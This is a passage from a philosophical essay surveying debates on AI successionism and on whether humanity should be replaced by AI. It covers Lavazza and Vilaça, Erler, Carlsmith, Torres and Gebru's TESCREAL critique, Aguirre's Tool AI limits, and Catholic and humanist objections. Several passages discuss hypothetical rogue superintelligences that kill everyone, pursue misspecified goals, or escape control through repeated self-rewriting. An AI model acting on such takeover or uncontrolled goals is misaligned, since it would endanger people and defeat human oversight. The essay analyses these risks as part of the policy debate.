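Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn her seriously ill daughter's manner so well that it can take the girl's place. They imagine humanoid robots that study particular people and take over their memories, tastes and affections. An algorithm would help decide which people to copy, since there would not be enough robots for everybody, and would filter out antisocial tendencies.

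They accept that these robots would probably not be conscious, but think they would have some value anyway. The robots might behave morally, even without anything like a moral motive, and might restart life from chemicals or speed up the evolution of simple organisms towards beings like us. The second suggestion is stronger, but a machine that brings back life is valuable in the way a seed bank is, and it could do this without being anything like a human child.

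AI itself might cause the extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of successors might defeat a rogue superintelligence, or that the superintelligence might serve as a "super-successor", because humans would have created and educated it. They compare this superintelligence to Cain, who killed his brother and later had good and bad descendants.

In the commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) finds neither answer satisfactory. A network of friendly AIs strong enough to stop a rogue superintelligence from interfering with the successors could presumably also stop it from killing everyone. A rogue AI might leave the successors alone, but relying on its goodwill would be poor insurance, and it would probably want their computing resources. The rogue AI is also unlikely to be a good successor itself. In the usual scenarios, it is an unconscious tool that pursues a badly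 specified goal, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly.

Erler's objections to accepting a rogue AI as humanity's heir are convincing if the machine is unconscious, but he does not show that it must be. A machine designed as a tool could still be conscious, just as human consciousness evolved without being designed. However, a conscious machine that gave people cancer to study it would not be the kind of heir Lavazza and Vilaça had in mind.

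Erler is equally doubtful about unconscious successors of any kind. He thinks very few people would choose extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if they became brilliant at chess or finished a novel that no conscious being would ever read. On some theories of personal identity, the robots could even be the people they copied, who would then survive human extinction but no longer be conscious. Erler considers this coherent but not very attractive, and suggests that the proposal is best read as a case for building conscious AI.

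Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* that people can try to prevent extinction and insure against it at the same time. They add that they don't wish to hasten it. This is true, and Erler had largely granted it, but it leaves open how much to spend on each. They also suggest hybrid successors that combine computers with human brain tissue grown in a laboratory, which might make consciousness more likely. However, the living tissue would make these successors less useful after a disaster that left the earth uninhabitable for living things.

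### Is it speciesist to prefer humans?

Shiller compares our attachment to humanity with bias in favour of our own sex or race. Larry Page's accusation against Musk was a blunter version of the same argument, which runs:

1. What someone is made of, and which species they belong to, do not matter morally in themselves.
2. Beings with the same capacities for happiness, suffering and thought therefore have equally important interests.
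3. So a future of AIs whose lives are at least as good as ours is at least as good as a human future, and only bias could make us prefer our own.

The first two steps are hard to reject. If a visitor from another planet broke her leg, it would be cruel to withhold painkillers because her cells contained no DNA. But the second step is about how to treat beings who exist, while the third compares beings who might exist. The person-affecting reply is that value is always value to someone, so a possible AI that nobody builds has no interests for us to neglect, whereas racists harm people who already exist.

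Lavazza and Vilaça discuss a related point by the bioethicist Murphy, that what is good for human beings need not be good for bacteria or viruses. If what is good depends on the kind of being, there may be no common scale on which an AI's life scores 90 and a human life 60. This makes Shiller's comparison harder but probably not impossible, since people do compare quite different lives. Hardly anyone doubts, for example, that a contented dog is better off than a tortured man.

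The strict version of the reply also has implications that few people can accept. If only effects on particular people count, the coal policy wrongs nobody, and creating a population in constant mild pain would be no worse than creating a happy one. The reply also no longer works once someone builds conscious AIs, because effects on them then count too. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that it would be extremely hard to avoid both endangering humanity and mistreating AIs that deserve moral concern. Anyone who wants to keep the future human on these grounds therefore has a strong reason not to create such AIs.

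Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the quarrel between Page and Musk in his 2024 essay *Should the Future Be Human?* He first questions whether AIs would have the traits that make humans valuable. They might not be conscious, might not be separate individuals, and might lack anything like art or curiosity, which could be accidents of human evolution. Page could answer these factual doubts by showing that AIs did have these traits. Alexander thinks some resistance to AI successors would remain even then. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill humanity and take over the solar system, and says he would want humanity to fight even if the aliens had rich inner lives and a splendid culture.

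The example shows that people may defend themselves against someone whose life is as valuable as theirs. This answers Page if the machines would push people aside by force. It does not answer Shiller, who wants nobody killed. To fit his proposal, the aliens would have to ask people to stop having children and leave the planet to them. It still seems that people could refuse without being bigots, just as a family may keep its house when a larger and happier family would like to live there. But a right to stay does not show that the future would be better if people stayed, so a successionist can grant everyone that right and still hope they won't use it.

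### Carlsmith on control and what is given

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people who warn about AI are biased. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he writes that the best single explanation for disagreement about the danger is how strongly people "other" the AIs, meaning how far they side with humans against AIs. But someone can side with humans and still be right about the danger.

In his ten-essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), Joe Carlsmith takes Hanson's accusation seriously but does not accept all of it. Carlsmith believes that AI could kill everyone, and he begins with a warning about trust, the story of Timothy Treadwell. Treadwell, the subject of Werner Herzog's film *Grizzly Man*, lived gently among bears until one ate him. But Carlsmith also worries about what he calls deep atheism, a basic mistrust of both nature and intelligence, for which Yudkowsky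 is his main example. If neither can be relied on to produce anything good, it seems that somebody with the right values must control the whole future.

That reasoning is hard to limit to machines. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky says, other humans may also want slightly wrong things, and nobody could safely give them unlimited power either. Carlsmith therefore thinks the problem of AI is partly the old political problem of how agents with different values can share a world. People have developed answers to it, such as tolerance, property and respect for boundaries. He thinks that someone who treats humans and AIs as rival maximisers, each trying to fill the universe with its favourite material, has forgotten this part of human ethics. Tolerance would not have saved Treadwell, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that it would be enough to make the future good.

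Carlsmith also asks whether shaping the values of future minds is a kind of tyranny, as C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man*. He mostly disagrees with Lewis, and distinguishes between creating Bob instead of Alice and brainwashing Alice until she resembles Bob. Parents who choose when to conceive do the former. Training an AI is harder to classify because engineers adjust a single system many thousands of times. If it became conscious early in the process, the later adjustments might be closer to brainwashing.

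Carlsmith's *On green* is the essay closest to the classical critics. He borrows a scheme from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which white stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion. Green stands for nature, tradition and letting things be. His model of green is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who once calmed an earthquake but lets the rain fall on him when other wizards would send it away. In a lecture on utopia, Le Guin said that anyone who rebuilds the world risks destroying "what in fact is".

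Yudkowsky's story "The Sword of the Good" reads like an answer to her. In it, a wizard warns that the Lord of Dark will destroy the balance of nature. The Lord of Dark replies that wizards talk about balance only when they cannot be bothered to help the starving and the sick. The hero decides that the Lord of Dark is right, kills the wizard, and lets the Lord of Dark take control of reality. Carlsmith shares much of the story's anger. He thinks green asks for too little, and wonders whether it can even explain why people may cure cancer. But he is disturbed that the hero gives a stranger unlimited power because the stranger's intentions are good. He also notices that Yudkowsky's fear of AI is itself rather green, since Yudkowsky fears that too much will change too fast and too much will be lost.

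People who dislike green usually reinterpret it as a reminder of something they already accept: that we know too little to meddle with complex systems, that we may violate others' rights, or that some things are beyond our power. Carlsmith thinks this leaves something out, because a superintelligence might have all the knowledge and power it needed, and respect for what exists would then matter more. Heidegger's *Gelassenheit* and Arendt's description of life as a free gift from nowhere express similar attitudes, but Carlsmith trusts what is given much less than they do. In the last essay of the series, he distinguishes trusting the world from loving or revering it, and says that a person can love it while looking directly at its horrors.

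The dispute between impersonal and person-affecting views leaves out this kind of love. Future humans do not exist yet, so it is hard to say that replacement would take anything from them. But humanity already exists, with its languages, families and ongoing debates, and people can love it as they love a person or a place. They can love it and still want to change it a great deal, as they would want to cure a sick child. Shiller could answer that this love is the attachment he asks us to set aside. But parents who refused to exchange their daughter for a happier child would not be misjudging the value of happiness.

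## Critics who reject superintelligence and the posthuman future together

Carlsmith loves humanity as it is but leaves room for it to become something else. Some critics of AI do not want that change. Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru think the hope for a posthuman future grew out of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Other writers object as humanists, some for religious reasons. Several of these critics reject superintelligence less firmly than they first appear to.

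### TESCREAL and the eugenicists

Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres used to be a longtermist philosopher and now thinks longtermism is deeply harmful. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics for the site. As DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells it out, the letters stand for seven movements:

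- Transhumanism.
- Extropianism, an early form of transhumanism whose followers want to settle space and to create or become many kinds of posthuman mind.
- Singularitarianism, the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism, which Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calls a near-synonym for extropianism.
- Rationalism, which here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better.
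- Effective altruism, which uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres published their full argument in 2024 in the journal *First Monday*. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces it by asking how AGI became a dominant goal in AI research. Their answer runs roughly as follows:

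1. Engineers can test a system that they built for a definite task, but nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything. Companies nevertheless treat AGI as a goal that needs no defence.
2. The seven movements supply the motive, because they promise that AGI will bring about a utopia.
3. These movements inherited their values from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.
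4. The eugenicists' prejudices came with the values, so the race for AGI harms the groups they despised and gives more power to a few companies.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for well-defined tasks instead.

The first step is good and does not depend on the history. Someone who had never heard of eugenics could still refuse to fly in an aircraft that nobody knew how to test. The second step competes with a simpler explanation of why companies and governments want AGI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, thinks companies want it because it could replace workers and capture a large part of the world's yearly output of $100 trillion, while governments want military power. They could want these things without a theory of posthumanity. Brennan adds that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements.

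The historical link in the third step is real. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society a few years later. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, though he expected other developments to make the issue moot. But people can accept an idea without accepting everything its inventors believed. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical method of regression, and people don't object to medical trials for using it. An idea's history can justify looking for the old prejudice in it, but critics still have to show that the prejudice is there.

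The most important difference between eugenics and transhumanism is coercion. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and many of them were patients in institutions who had no say in the matter. The Transhumanist Declaration of 1998 calls for wide personal choice instead. In 2001 the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg argued for a right to change one's own body, the same right that the officials who sterilised people had violated. He reasoned that because a disabled man's body is his own, nobody may force him to have corrective surgery, and that for the same reason nobody may stop another man from turning his skin green.

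Voluntary choice protects adults better than it protects children, who cannot agree to what their parents choose for them. It may also not stay voluntary. In *The End Is Only the Beginning*, published in The American Scholar and adapted from his book *The Revolt Against Humanity*, the critic Adam Kirsch predicts that parents will one day refuse gene editing for an inherited disease about as rarely as they now refuse a blood transfusion for a child, and that refusing will cause similar indignation. Courts already order transfusions against parents' wishes. Most people think the courts are right, but the example shows how a choice that nearly everyone makes can become a duty. Yudkowsky's doubts about whether people should have ordinary children also suggest that enhancement could become a duty. He proposes no law, but Torres has reason to be uneasy about these doubts.

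### What the label explains

Brennan thinks the label is useful for showing outsiders what some people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, and Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

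Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live for a thousand years or settle other galaxies. It is also impossible to predict from the label what someone wants governments to do, since it covers both Yudkowsky and Andreessen. Their views may look alike to an outsider, as the two American parties might, but the differences matter to anyone who has to choose between them.

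Torres also warns that longtermists might sacrifice people alive today for the sake of trillions who may never exist. This objection is fair if someone applies the arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste* without any other moral rule. But Brennan points out that people who worry about AI generally expect the danger well before 2100, so they do not need enormous numbers of future people to justify their concern. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, without counting any posthumans. Brennan also notes that most victims of climate change are not yet born, and Torres wants governments to protect them.

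### Two ways for a species to end

In a 2025 article for Truthdig, Torres attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* using a distinction from the academic literature on extinction. Terminal extinction happens when our species dies out, and final extinction happens when it dies out without leaving posthuman heirs.

| What happens | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| A comet kills everyone next year | Yes | Yes |
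| Every family comes to choose enhanced children, and the last *Homo sapiens* dies of old age | Yes | No |
| Posthumans settle the galaxy while humans keep the earth | No | No |
| A machine kills everyone and turns the solar system into a calculating device | Yes | Only if the machine is not an heir |

Torres's claim that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction cannot be quite right, as the last row shows. If Bostrom's calculating device counts as posthuman, and so as an heir, a machine could kill everyone without causing a final extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares would still call that a catastrophe because they care about what the heirs are like, which neither term covers.

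Torres mainly argues that *Homo sapiens* disappears whether or not researchers solve alignment. If they fail, an uncontrolled superintelligence kills everyone. If they succeed, a controlled one builds a utopia for posthumans, who push our species aside and then eliminate it. Torres calls the second outcome digital eugenics and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Torres treats two very different events as the same loss. A flood can empty a village overnight, or the village can empty over eighty years as the children move to the city and the old people die at home. Someone who loved the village loses it either way, and may grieve just as much over the slow loss. But in the second case nobody drowned, and the children chose to leave. To show that success would be as bad as failure, Torres would have to show that posthumans would get rid of people who wanted to stay.

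Yudkowsky and Soares's published work does not support that, since Yudkowsky would let people now alive refuse brain upgrades. Torres also goes too far in saying that they do not care whether our species goes extinct. The claim that they want superintelligence as quickly as possible is hard to reconcile with their campaign for a long halt. But neither promises that ordinary humans will still exist in a thousand years.

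Torres's other reason for a permanent ban is that nobody could keep a superintelligence under control for long. The article quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares safe AI to a perpetual motion machine because the system would keep rewriting itself and each version would have to be as safe as the last. Suppose each rewrite has a chance *p* of going wrong. The chance that the machine is still safe after *n* rewrites is

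(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in 10,000, the machine has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 rewrites, but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 100,000. If the risk stays constant, disaster becomes almost certain after enough rewrites. But the risk might fall as the machine gets better at checking its own work. If the first rewrite carries a risk of 1 per cent and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent. Unlike perpetual motion, a risk that shrinks like this breaks no known law, though nobody has shown how to build a machine that has it. This uncertainty is a good reason to stop for now, but a weaker reason to stop forever, because people might learn how to build such a machine.

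A permanent ban would also need permanent enforcement. Torres criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to use military force against a country that breaks an agreement to halt, because it could lead to nuclear war. Brennan replies that Torres also wants a moratorium and does not explain how to enforce it without threatening force. This reply seems right, and the problem is, if anything, worse for Torres, because a permanent ban gives governments more occasions to use force.

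### "Humanity" and "us"

One part of the Truthdig article remains valid despite these objections. It quotes the book's statement that humanity should not "go extinct and be replaced by something bleak". The bleakness matters enormously to Yudkowsky and Soares, who would regard a future of kind and happy descendants as humanity's success even if none of them were *Homo sapiens*. Most readers, however, will take the extinction to be the disaster and the bleakness to make it worse.

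A similar case is a donor who gives money to save a theatre and later learns that by "theatre" the fundraisers meant the acting company, and that they always planned to sell the building. Nobody lied to her, and the company may be more valuable than the building, but she would still have liked to know about the plan.

Kirsch finds the same ambiguity in Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020) and put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Ord writes that trillions of years lie ahead of us. Kirsch questions the word "us", because no being that lived to see most of those years would be human in the present sense. Ord acknowledges this openly. He says he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish, not because its members are *Homo sapiens*, and expects that reaching its full potential would mean becoming something else.

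Whether "humanity" means only the human species or also its possible heirs makes no practical difference if a superintelligence would kill everyone, because both would be lost. Torres and Yudkowsky could support the same halt. They would disagree once alignment was solved, and the people who solved it might by then have considerable influence over what happened next. Supporters of a halt who want their descendants to be human would therefore be wise to ask now who will decide what happens then.

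### Is it a religion?

Torres also describes TESCREAL as a secular religion, in which atheists who missed the idea of heaven set out to build one. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, wrote a book on the theme, *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He has been a visiting researcher at the robotics institute of Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's university, according to the podcast Hunger for Wholeness. A review of Kirsch's book in The New York Review of Books calls transhumanism more interesting as a religious idea than as a forecast. According to the review, transhumanists believe that humanity has fallen and that technology will redeem it, as Christians believe God will.

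An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares stories about technology with religious prophecies of the end. In these prophecies, a time of suffering usually spares only the worthy, humanity's survival is uncertain, a higher power intervenes, and a new age begins. Yudkowsky's hopes fit this pattern fairly well, with aligned superintelligence as the higher power.

But true stories can fit the pattern too. The essay's example of a secular rescue is scientists who work out at the last moment how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the earth, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one and changed its orbit. A panel deciding whether to fund such a mission would want to know about orbits, and the story's resemblance to the Book of Revelation would be irrelevant.

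Brennan instead answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in this. If a community that works for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan is in favour of religion. This reply is fair, but it does not address the more damaging part of the charge, that believers go on believing after their predictions fail.

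Kirsch says that the great breakthroughs always seem to lie just over the horizon, and quotes Bostrom's own joke that radical forecasters like to say "two decades" because it is near enough to be exciting but far enough away to be safe. Some past predictions support Kirsch's point. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living until technology could reverse ageing, which he expected in the 2010s. It did not happen. In 2008 the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey said that the first person to live to a thousand had already been born, which nobody can confirm for at least eight centuries. Torres reports that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that machines would overtake people in 2021, and soon changed the date to 2025.

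Forecasts of AGI, however, have shortened as AI systems have improved. According to Aguirre, expert estimates of the time left until AGI fell within ten years from decades or centuries to less than a decade. This makes them less suspect than a forecast that always stays twenty years away. The charge that these beliefs are religious is therefore stronger against confident promises of immortality than against warnings about AI. It is strongest against Verdon, who speaks of faith himself.

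### Catholic humanism

The Catholic objection to transhumanism is that people do not create their own worth. In Genesis, God creates humankind in his image, and Catholic teaching takes this to give every person the same dignity, regardless of health or intelligence. In 2004 the Vatican's International Theological Commission denied that people have a full right to do as they wish with their own biological nature. It considered genetic treatment of disease acceptable in itself if the risks were not too great, but rejected any attempt to engineer superhuman beings.

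Pope Leo XIV has since made AI one of the main subjects of his papacy. On 15 May 2026 he signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence" (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers. This suggests that he sees AI partly as the latest in a series of machines that affect people who depend on their work.

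In Catholic teaching, human dignity does not depend on ability. A believer therefore has no reason to step aside for a cleverer machine, just as a slow child has no duty to make way for a quick one. For believers, this fully answers Sutton. The charge of humanism partly applies, since the doctrine gives human beings a special place, but the Church defends that place. Readers without faith will not accept the defence, and Ellul had the same difficulty.

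Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, presents a secular argument against very long lives from the philosopher Larry Temkin. A grandmother of sixty, a mother of thirty-five and a daughter of nine are at entirely different stages of life, but at 10,060, 10,035 and 10,009 there would be almost no difference between them. The magazine concludes that life in a body has a shape, and that a true humanism accepts its risks and limits.

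Temkin's family would also be unusual in having had a nine-year-old so recently. If eight billion people each lived for ten thousand years, about 800,000 births a year would replace the dead, compared with roughly 130 million births today, and only about one person in 550 would be under eighteen. Someone who values childhood, or being a grandparent, has reason to hesitate. But a 150-year-old woman could still be at a very different stage of life from her great-grandchildren. The argument is strongest against Yudkowsky's million-year lifespans and very weak against curing the diseases of old age.

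### Aguirre's closed gates

Aguirre, a cosmologist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, defines AGI by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task), and high intelligence. Current systems may have one or two of these to a high degree. He thinks the danger comes from combining all three, which would let machines replace people altogether. He does not base this warning on religion or on a theory of human nature.

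He therefore recommends what he calls Tool AI, which can be very powerful as long as it lacks the full combination. A program that designs drugs might be far better at chemistry than any chemist and still do nothing until a chemist gave it a task. To keep companies from going further, he wants governments to do four things:

- measure and report the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems;
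- set hard limits on it, partly through security features in the chips;
- make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for any harm, so that a victim need not prove negligence;
- regulate more strictly as a system becomes more capable.

He thinks governments could enforce the limits because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Unlike Ellul, he believes governments can decide not to build AGI. The plan's weakness is that a good tool is often more profitable if it needs less supervision. A company that sells a program to chemists will want it to choose its own experiments, then order its own supplies, and each small step adds autonomy. The limits on computing power would slow this down, but they wouldn't settle how much autonomy a program can have before it stops being a tool.

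Several of Aguirre's reasons would still hold if alignment worked perfectly. A few companies could take over most economic activity, and rival states might go to war rather than let an enemy get AGI first. He also calls superhuman AGI a "replacement species" and says the future would belong to it even if it treated people well. He objects to control successionism as such, whereas Yudkowsky mainly objects to a bad successor.

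Aguirre's reasons don't depend on transhumanism. A farmer who hopes to live to eighty, has never thought about galaxies and wants his grandchildren to be much like himself can accept all of them. He can also accept the basic case for danger, which is that companies are building machines more capable than people, that nobody knows how to control them, and that they might kill us. These are claims about engineering and competition. Transhumanists made them early, perhaps because they took superintelligence seriously before most people did.

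Aguirre leaves open the possibility of building superintelligence later, though his title, *Keep the Future Human*, suggests otherwise. He begins the chapter *Engineering the future* by supposing that humanity chooses not to let machines supplant it, "at least for a while!" In the executive summary, he writes that people may eventually choose to build more sovereign systems that are less like tools and more like wise benefactors. In the conclusion on the website, he calls for strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion before anyone does so. Torres faults Yudkowsky and Soares for omitting "in the near future" from their title, and Aguirre's title omits a similar qualification.

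| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Torres | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is feared? | A machine that kills everyone and leaves nothing of value | That, and also the utopia that might follow success | Loss of human control, war, and power in a few hands |
| Who counts as an heir? | Any beings who care about one another and live full lives | Future humans | Humans, unless humanity as a whole decides otherwise |
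| Does technology follow its own course? | No, a treaty could stop the race | No, though money makes a ban hard to imagine | No, governments can limit computing power |
| What must survive? | Care, consciousness and variety | Our species and the living earth | Human control of the future |
| What does delay cost? | Little for now, but a great deal if it lasts forever | Nothing, since superintelligence would kill everyone | Little, because AI tools can provide most of the benefits |

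The charge of nostalgia hardly applies to Aguirre, who wants new medicines, better schools and faster science. The charge of humanism mostly doesn't apply either, because he never says what a human being essentially is and relies instead on the claim that most people do not want a machine to replace them. If most people changed their minds, he would have to accept replacement.

Torres is more vulnerable to both charges. They want people to value our species as an end in itself, out of love for humanity and the planet, but say little about why the species matters more than the heirs it might have. Love may be reason enough for someone who feels it, but it is no argument for someone who feels the same love for posthuman children. Torres also cares about octopuses and other animals, so the view is not a simple claim of human superiority.

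On nostalgia, Brennan quotes earlier writings in which Torres asked the world to slow down or completely halt technological innovation, stop economic growth and learn humility from Indigenous wisdom. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of all children lived to the age of fifteen, while 96 per cent do now, and asks what would become of premature babies who depend on machines. This is a decisive objection to a complete halt. But Brennan admits that Torres may have put the point more strongly than intended, and the Truthdig article suggests the same. It says the world was about to spend 1.5 trillion dollars in a year on the race to superintelligence, and that the money would be better spent on ecosystems, poverty and free health care for all. Free health care would require hospitals, including some with the machines that premature babies depend on.

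### Kirsch and the case for being sorry

Kirsch shares the humanists' discomfort but does not quite reach their conclusion. *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) discusses transhumanists alongside a group of environmental pessimists who think the earth would be better off without people. One of them, the philosopher Patricia MacCormack, wants everybody to stop having children and regrets that plague and war did not wipe humanity out. In Kirsch's view, both groups believe that humanity's reign is nearly over and that we should welcome its end.

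Kirsch groups MacCormack with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which makes the book lively but hides a large difference. MacCormack regrets missing human extinction, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky have spent decades trying to prevent. They want people to become something greater, and humanity might die out before that could happen. *The New York Review of Books* similarly objects that, elsewhere in the book, Kirsch counts some philosophers as opponents of humanity when they only deny a sharp boundary between people and things.

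Kirsch also criticizes the bioethicist Leon Kass, a leading opponent of transhumanism. Kass wrote that disgust can express a wisdom that reason cannot put into words, and he trusted it as a guide to human cloning. Kirsch replies that most people once felt the same disgust at homosexuality and interracial marriage. Those prejudices weakened only when people examined them, which Kass was asking them not to do. Kass is the clearest target here for the charge of humanism, because he thinks limits make human beings what they are. His better argument is that effort gives achievements their value. If a treatment made everyone a greater composer than Mozart, composing as well as Mozart would be nothing to be proud of. But enhanced composers could presumably attempt music that was difficult even for them, and they could still fail.

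According to Commonweal, Kirsch ends by suggesting that even a true humanist might have to welcome, with sorrow, a world without human beings. He therefore does not belong with Torres or Aguirre. He is better than most transhumanists at describing what would disappear, but he wonders whether humanism can consistently object to losing it, since humanism has always admired the wish to surpass oneself.

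Kurzweil said that electronic circuits are more than a million times faster than the switches in a brain. Kirsch calculated that an artificial Einstein would then get through about 2,739 years of Einstein's thoughts in a day, and asked what reason people would have to go on existing. A review in *The New York Review of Books* replies that only something with a job to do can become obsolete. A better machine can replace a typewriter because a typewriter is for typing, but a human being is not for anything. This is a good reply to successionists who think that cleverer minds make us redundant, and Anders would have recognised it. But it doesn't reduce the danger that machines will kill people, which they could do whether or not people are obsolete.

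The review also says that the owners of technology, not the technology itself, make workers and artists obsolete when they use it for profit. On this view, Musk, who founded a company to connect brains to computers so that people could keep up with AI, is really afraid of capitalism. Feenberg would agree that owners make choices. But a socialist government that built an uncontrolled superintelligence would face nearly the same problem, so capitalism better explains the rush to build superintelligence than why it would be dangerous.

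### Humanism without a fixed nature

In the interview *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, complains that people now dismiss humanists like her as stuck in the past. She thinks the real problem is that people have lost faith in one another. She says they are lonelier, busier and more tired, and that institutions and local networks of care have broken down. Instead of repairing these, she says, some people treat their loss of faith as a more enlightened way of thinking.

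Loneliness may well help explain why contempt for humanity has recently found a larger audience. It explains less about where transhumanism came from, since More and Bostrom were writing before social media existed, and most of what they wrote was cheerful. The explanation also can't show that transhumanists are wrong, for the same reason that Kulveit's explanation of successionism couldn't refute it.

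Vallor argues that one can favour human beings without opposing technology. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that people have no ready-made nature and must continually make themselves. She compares today's AI systems to mirrors, because engineers train them on records of what people have already said and done. A society that let such systems make its decisions would tend to repeat its past, including its injustices. On this account, AI enthusiasts are the ones looking backwards. The argument is strong for a program that picks job applicants by comparing them with earlier employees, but weaker for the systems Sutton wants, which would learn from their own experience.

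Three days after the Vatican released the encyclical, Sigal Samuel called in Vox for a new humanism before the successionists win. Both she and Vallor want humanists to be able to say what is good about human life without claiming that human nature never changes. This makes it much harder to accuse them of humanism in the old sense, but it also leaves them without the simplest objection to a posthuman future. If people have always made themselves, nobody can call further changes a betrayal of what people are. Transhumanists quote Pico to make this argument.

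Humanists can object to how people remake themselves without saying what a child must be like. Suppose the best schools begin to prefer gene-edited children. No law requires editing and each family makes its own choice, but within thirty years hardly any parents dare to refuse. People have then remade themselves without ever deciding together to do so. If citizens had instead argued about it for a generation, voted for the edited future and kept good schools open to every other child, a humanist could still regret the result but would need a different objection.

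## Do the charges of nostalgia and humanism still apply?

A person's hopes for humanity's descendants do not determine their view of AI policy. Someone who would vote for the gene-edited future and someone who would regret it could both want to halt the development of superintelligence.

| | What is feared? | Who counts as an heir? | Does technology follow its own course? | What must survive? | What does delay cost? |
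|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical critics | People treating everything, themselves included, as a resource; loss of freedom | Human children, mostly taken for granted | Ellul: very nearly. Mumford: no | Freedom, or another way of seeing the world | They hardly considered it |
| Bostrom | Losing most of what the future could hold | Posthumans, including digital minds | Largely, until just before AGI is launched | The chance of very good posthuman lives | Little if future people count, a lot if only the living do |
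| Yudkowsky and Soares | A machine that kills everyone and leaves nothing of value | Any beings who care about one another and live full lives | No, a treaty could stop the race | Care, consciousness and variety | Little for now, a great deal if it lasts forever |
| Moravec and Sutton | Very little | Machines, as children of human culture or as the more intelligent beings | Yes, or at least nobody can steer it | Culture (Moravec), growing intelligence (Sutton) | Little, since succession will come anyway |
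| Verdon | Regulation and stagnation | More intelligent systems on any substrate | Yes, though people can slow it | Growth in intelligence and energy use | Lost growth |
| Faggella | A race that produces an unworthy AI | A conscious AI that keeps gaining new powers | Partly, since people can choose what follows them | Consciousness and open-ended development | Little, if it improves the successor |
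| Shiller | Spending scarce resources on worse lives | Artificial creatures with better lives than ours | No, people would choose replacement | Well-being | Generations that live less well than they might |
| Torres | Extinction, and also the utopia that might follow success | Future humans | No, though money makes a ban hard | Our species and the living earth | Nothing |
| Aguirre | Loss of human control, war, power in few hands | Humans, unless humanity decides otherwise | No, governments can limit computing power | Human control of the future | Little |

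Yudkowsky, Faggella, Torres and Aguirre could all support the same treaty. Surprisingly, enthusiasts such as Moravec and Verdon now come closest to Ellul's view that technology follows its own course and nobody can steer it. Most of those who warn about AI think governments could stop it, and asking for a treaty would make little sense otherwise.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives a reason to disagree with Ellul here. Nielsen is a physicist who calls himself an optimist and still finds it plausible that superintelligence could end humanity. He grants that early inventions may have been close to inevitable, but argues that the number of possible technologies grows exponentially, so people will never invent most of them. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten components from a thousand, and eight billion people each trying one combination every second would need about a million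 years to try them all. What people look for therefore affects which technologies they find. The argument gives good reason to think that no particular design is inevitable. It gives less reason to think that superintelligence is avoidable, because many different designs might lead to it and several rich companies are looking for one.

### How common these views are

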